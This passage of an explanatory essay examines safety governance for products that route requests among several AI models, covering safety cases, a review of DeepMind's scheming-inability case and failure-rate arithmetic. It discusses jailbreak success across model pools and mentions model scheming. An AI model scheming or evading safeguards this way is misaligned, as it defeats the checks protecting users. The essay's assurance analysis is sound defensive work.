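- The developer must keep a detailed description of how its models fit into AI systems, as far as it knows.

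The incident rule is hard to follow without a record of which model answered. A developer that replaces a router's default model might also have to update its report if the change is large enough.

The code lets developers do less for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than one they have already assessed. A smaller model in the same family could qualify partly because it scores no higher on capability tests. But the developer must also be unaware of any difference in behaviour or safeguards that would materially increase the risk, so a missing classifier could count against it. These provisions do not limit the failure rate of a whole pool of models. The code's list of specified risks, which includes weapons and cyberattacks, is also much narrower than the range of harms a customer might care about. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet the EU's rules and a Californian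 law, also defines its scope in terms of models.

A safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use, could go further. Industries such as aviation and nuclear power already rely on safety cases. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, calls them an "aspirational north star". Its first guidelines cover training runs for advanced models, so they don't address what can be promised about a routed product.

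Even a safety case for one model can leave unclear what the system includes. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) examined Google DeepMind's argument that a model lacked the ability to scheme, meaning to pursue hidden goals. The reviewers could not tell whether "AI model" meant the language model alone or also its tools, memory and guardrails. They recommend giving reviewers a description of the whole system and the setting where people will use it. For a routed product, that description would have to list the models in the pool, the fallback models and the rules for switching.

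*AI Safety* (2026) argues more generally that a system and its safeguards can need assurance as a single unit. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) proposes building safety cases from reusable modules, with a pattern for systems that keep changing. That suits a pool whose models change often, because a company could replace the module for one model and keep the rest. It would still have to recheck the router. In the example where the failure rate rose from 5.5% to 7.3%, the new model's module would have looked like an improvement.

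### When several models are safer than one

Using several models can also reduce risk. If a company uses one model for everything, a flaw in that model can affect any request. Different models may fail on different requests, and a second model can catch the first one's mistakes. OpenAI trains its models to refuse dangerous biology requests and trains its classifiers separately to "decorrelate" the two, so that they are less likely to fail together.

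How often a system of several models fails depends on how the models are connected. Suppose three models each fail on a particular harmful request 10% of the time, independently. If they are alternatives and a user can try each one once, the chance of at least one harmful answer is 1 − 0.9³, or about 27%. If they are successive checks and a harmful answer must get past all three, the chance is 0.1³, or 0.1%. A router makes models alternatives, while a safety classifier adds a check. Models that fail on different requests therefore make successive checks more reliable, but they also give a persistent user more chances to get a harmful answer when the models are alternatives.

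Long tasks are a partial exception. According to OpenAI, serious help with a cyberattack takes dozens to hundreds of turns, and the attack quickly becomes harder if each turn needs a new jailbreak. A pool of different models could add to that difficulty. If a jailbreak works on two models out of three and each of ten steps goes to one of the three at random, the chance that it works every time is (2/3)¹⁰, or under 2%. But the attacker may be able to retry failed steps, and routers that stay with one model to save money through caching lose most of this benefit.

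The argument for bounded components is stronger because it doesn't depend on how the models behave. Suppose ordinary software stops the support chat from refunding more than $50 on one request or $1,000 in a day. The company can then lose at most $1,000 a day in wrong refunds, whichever model answers and however badly it fails. These limits don't prevent the chat from giving bad advice.
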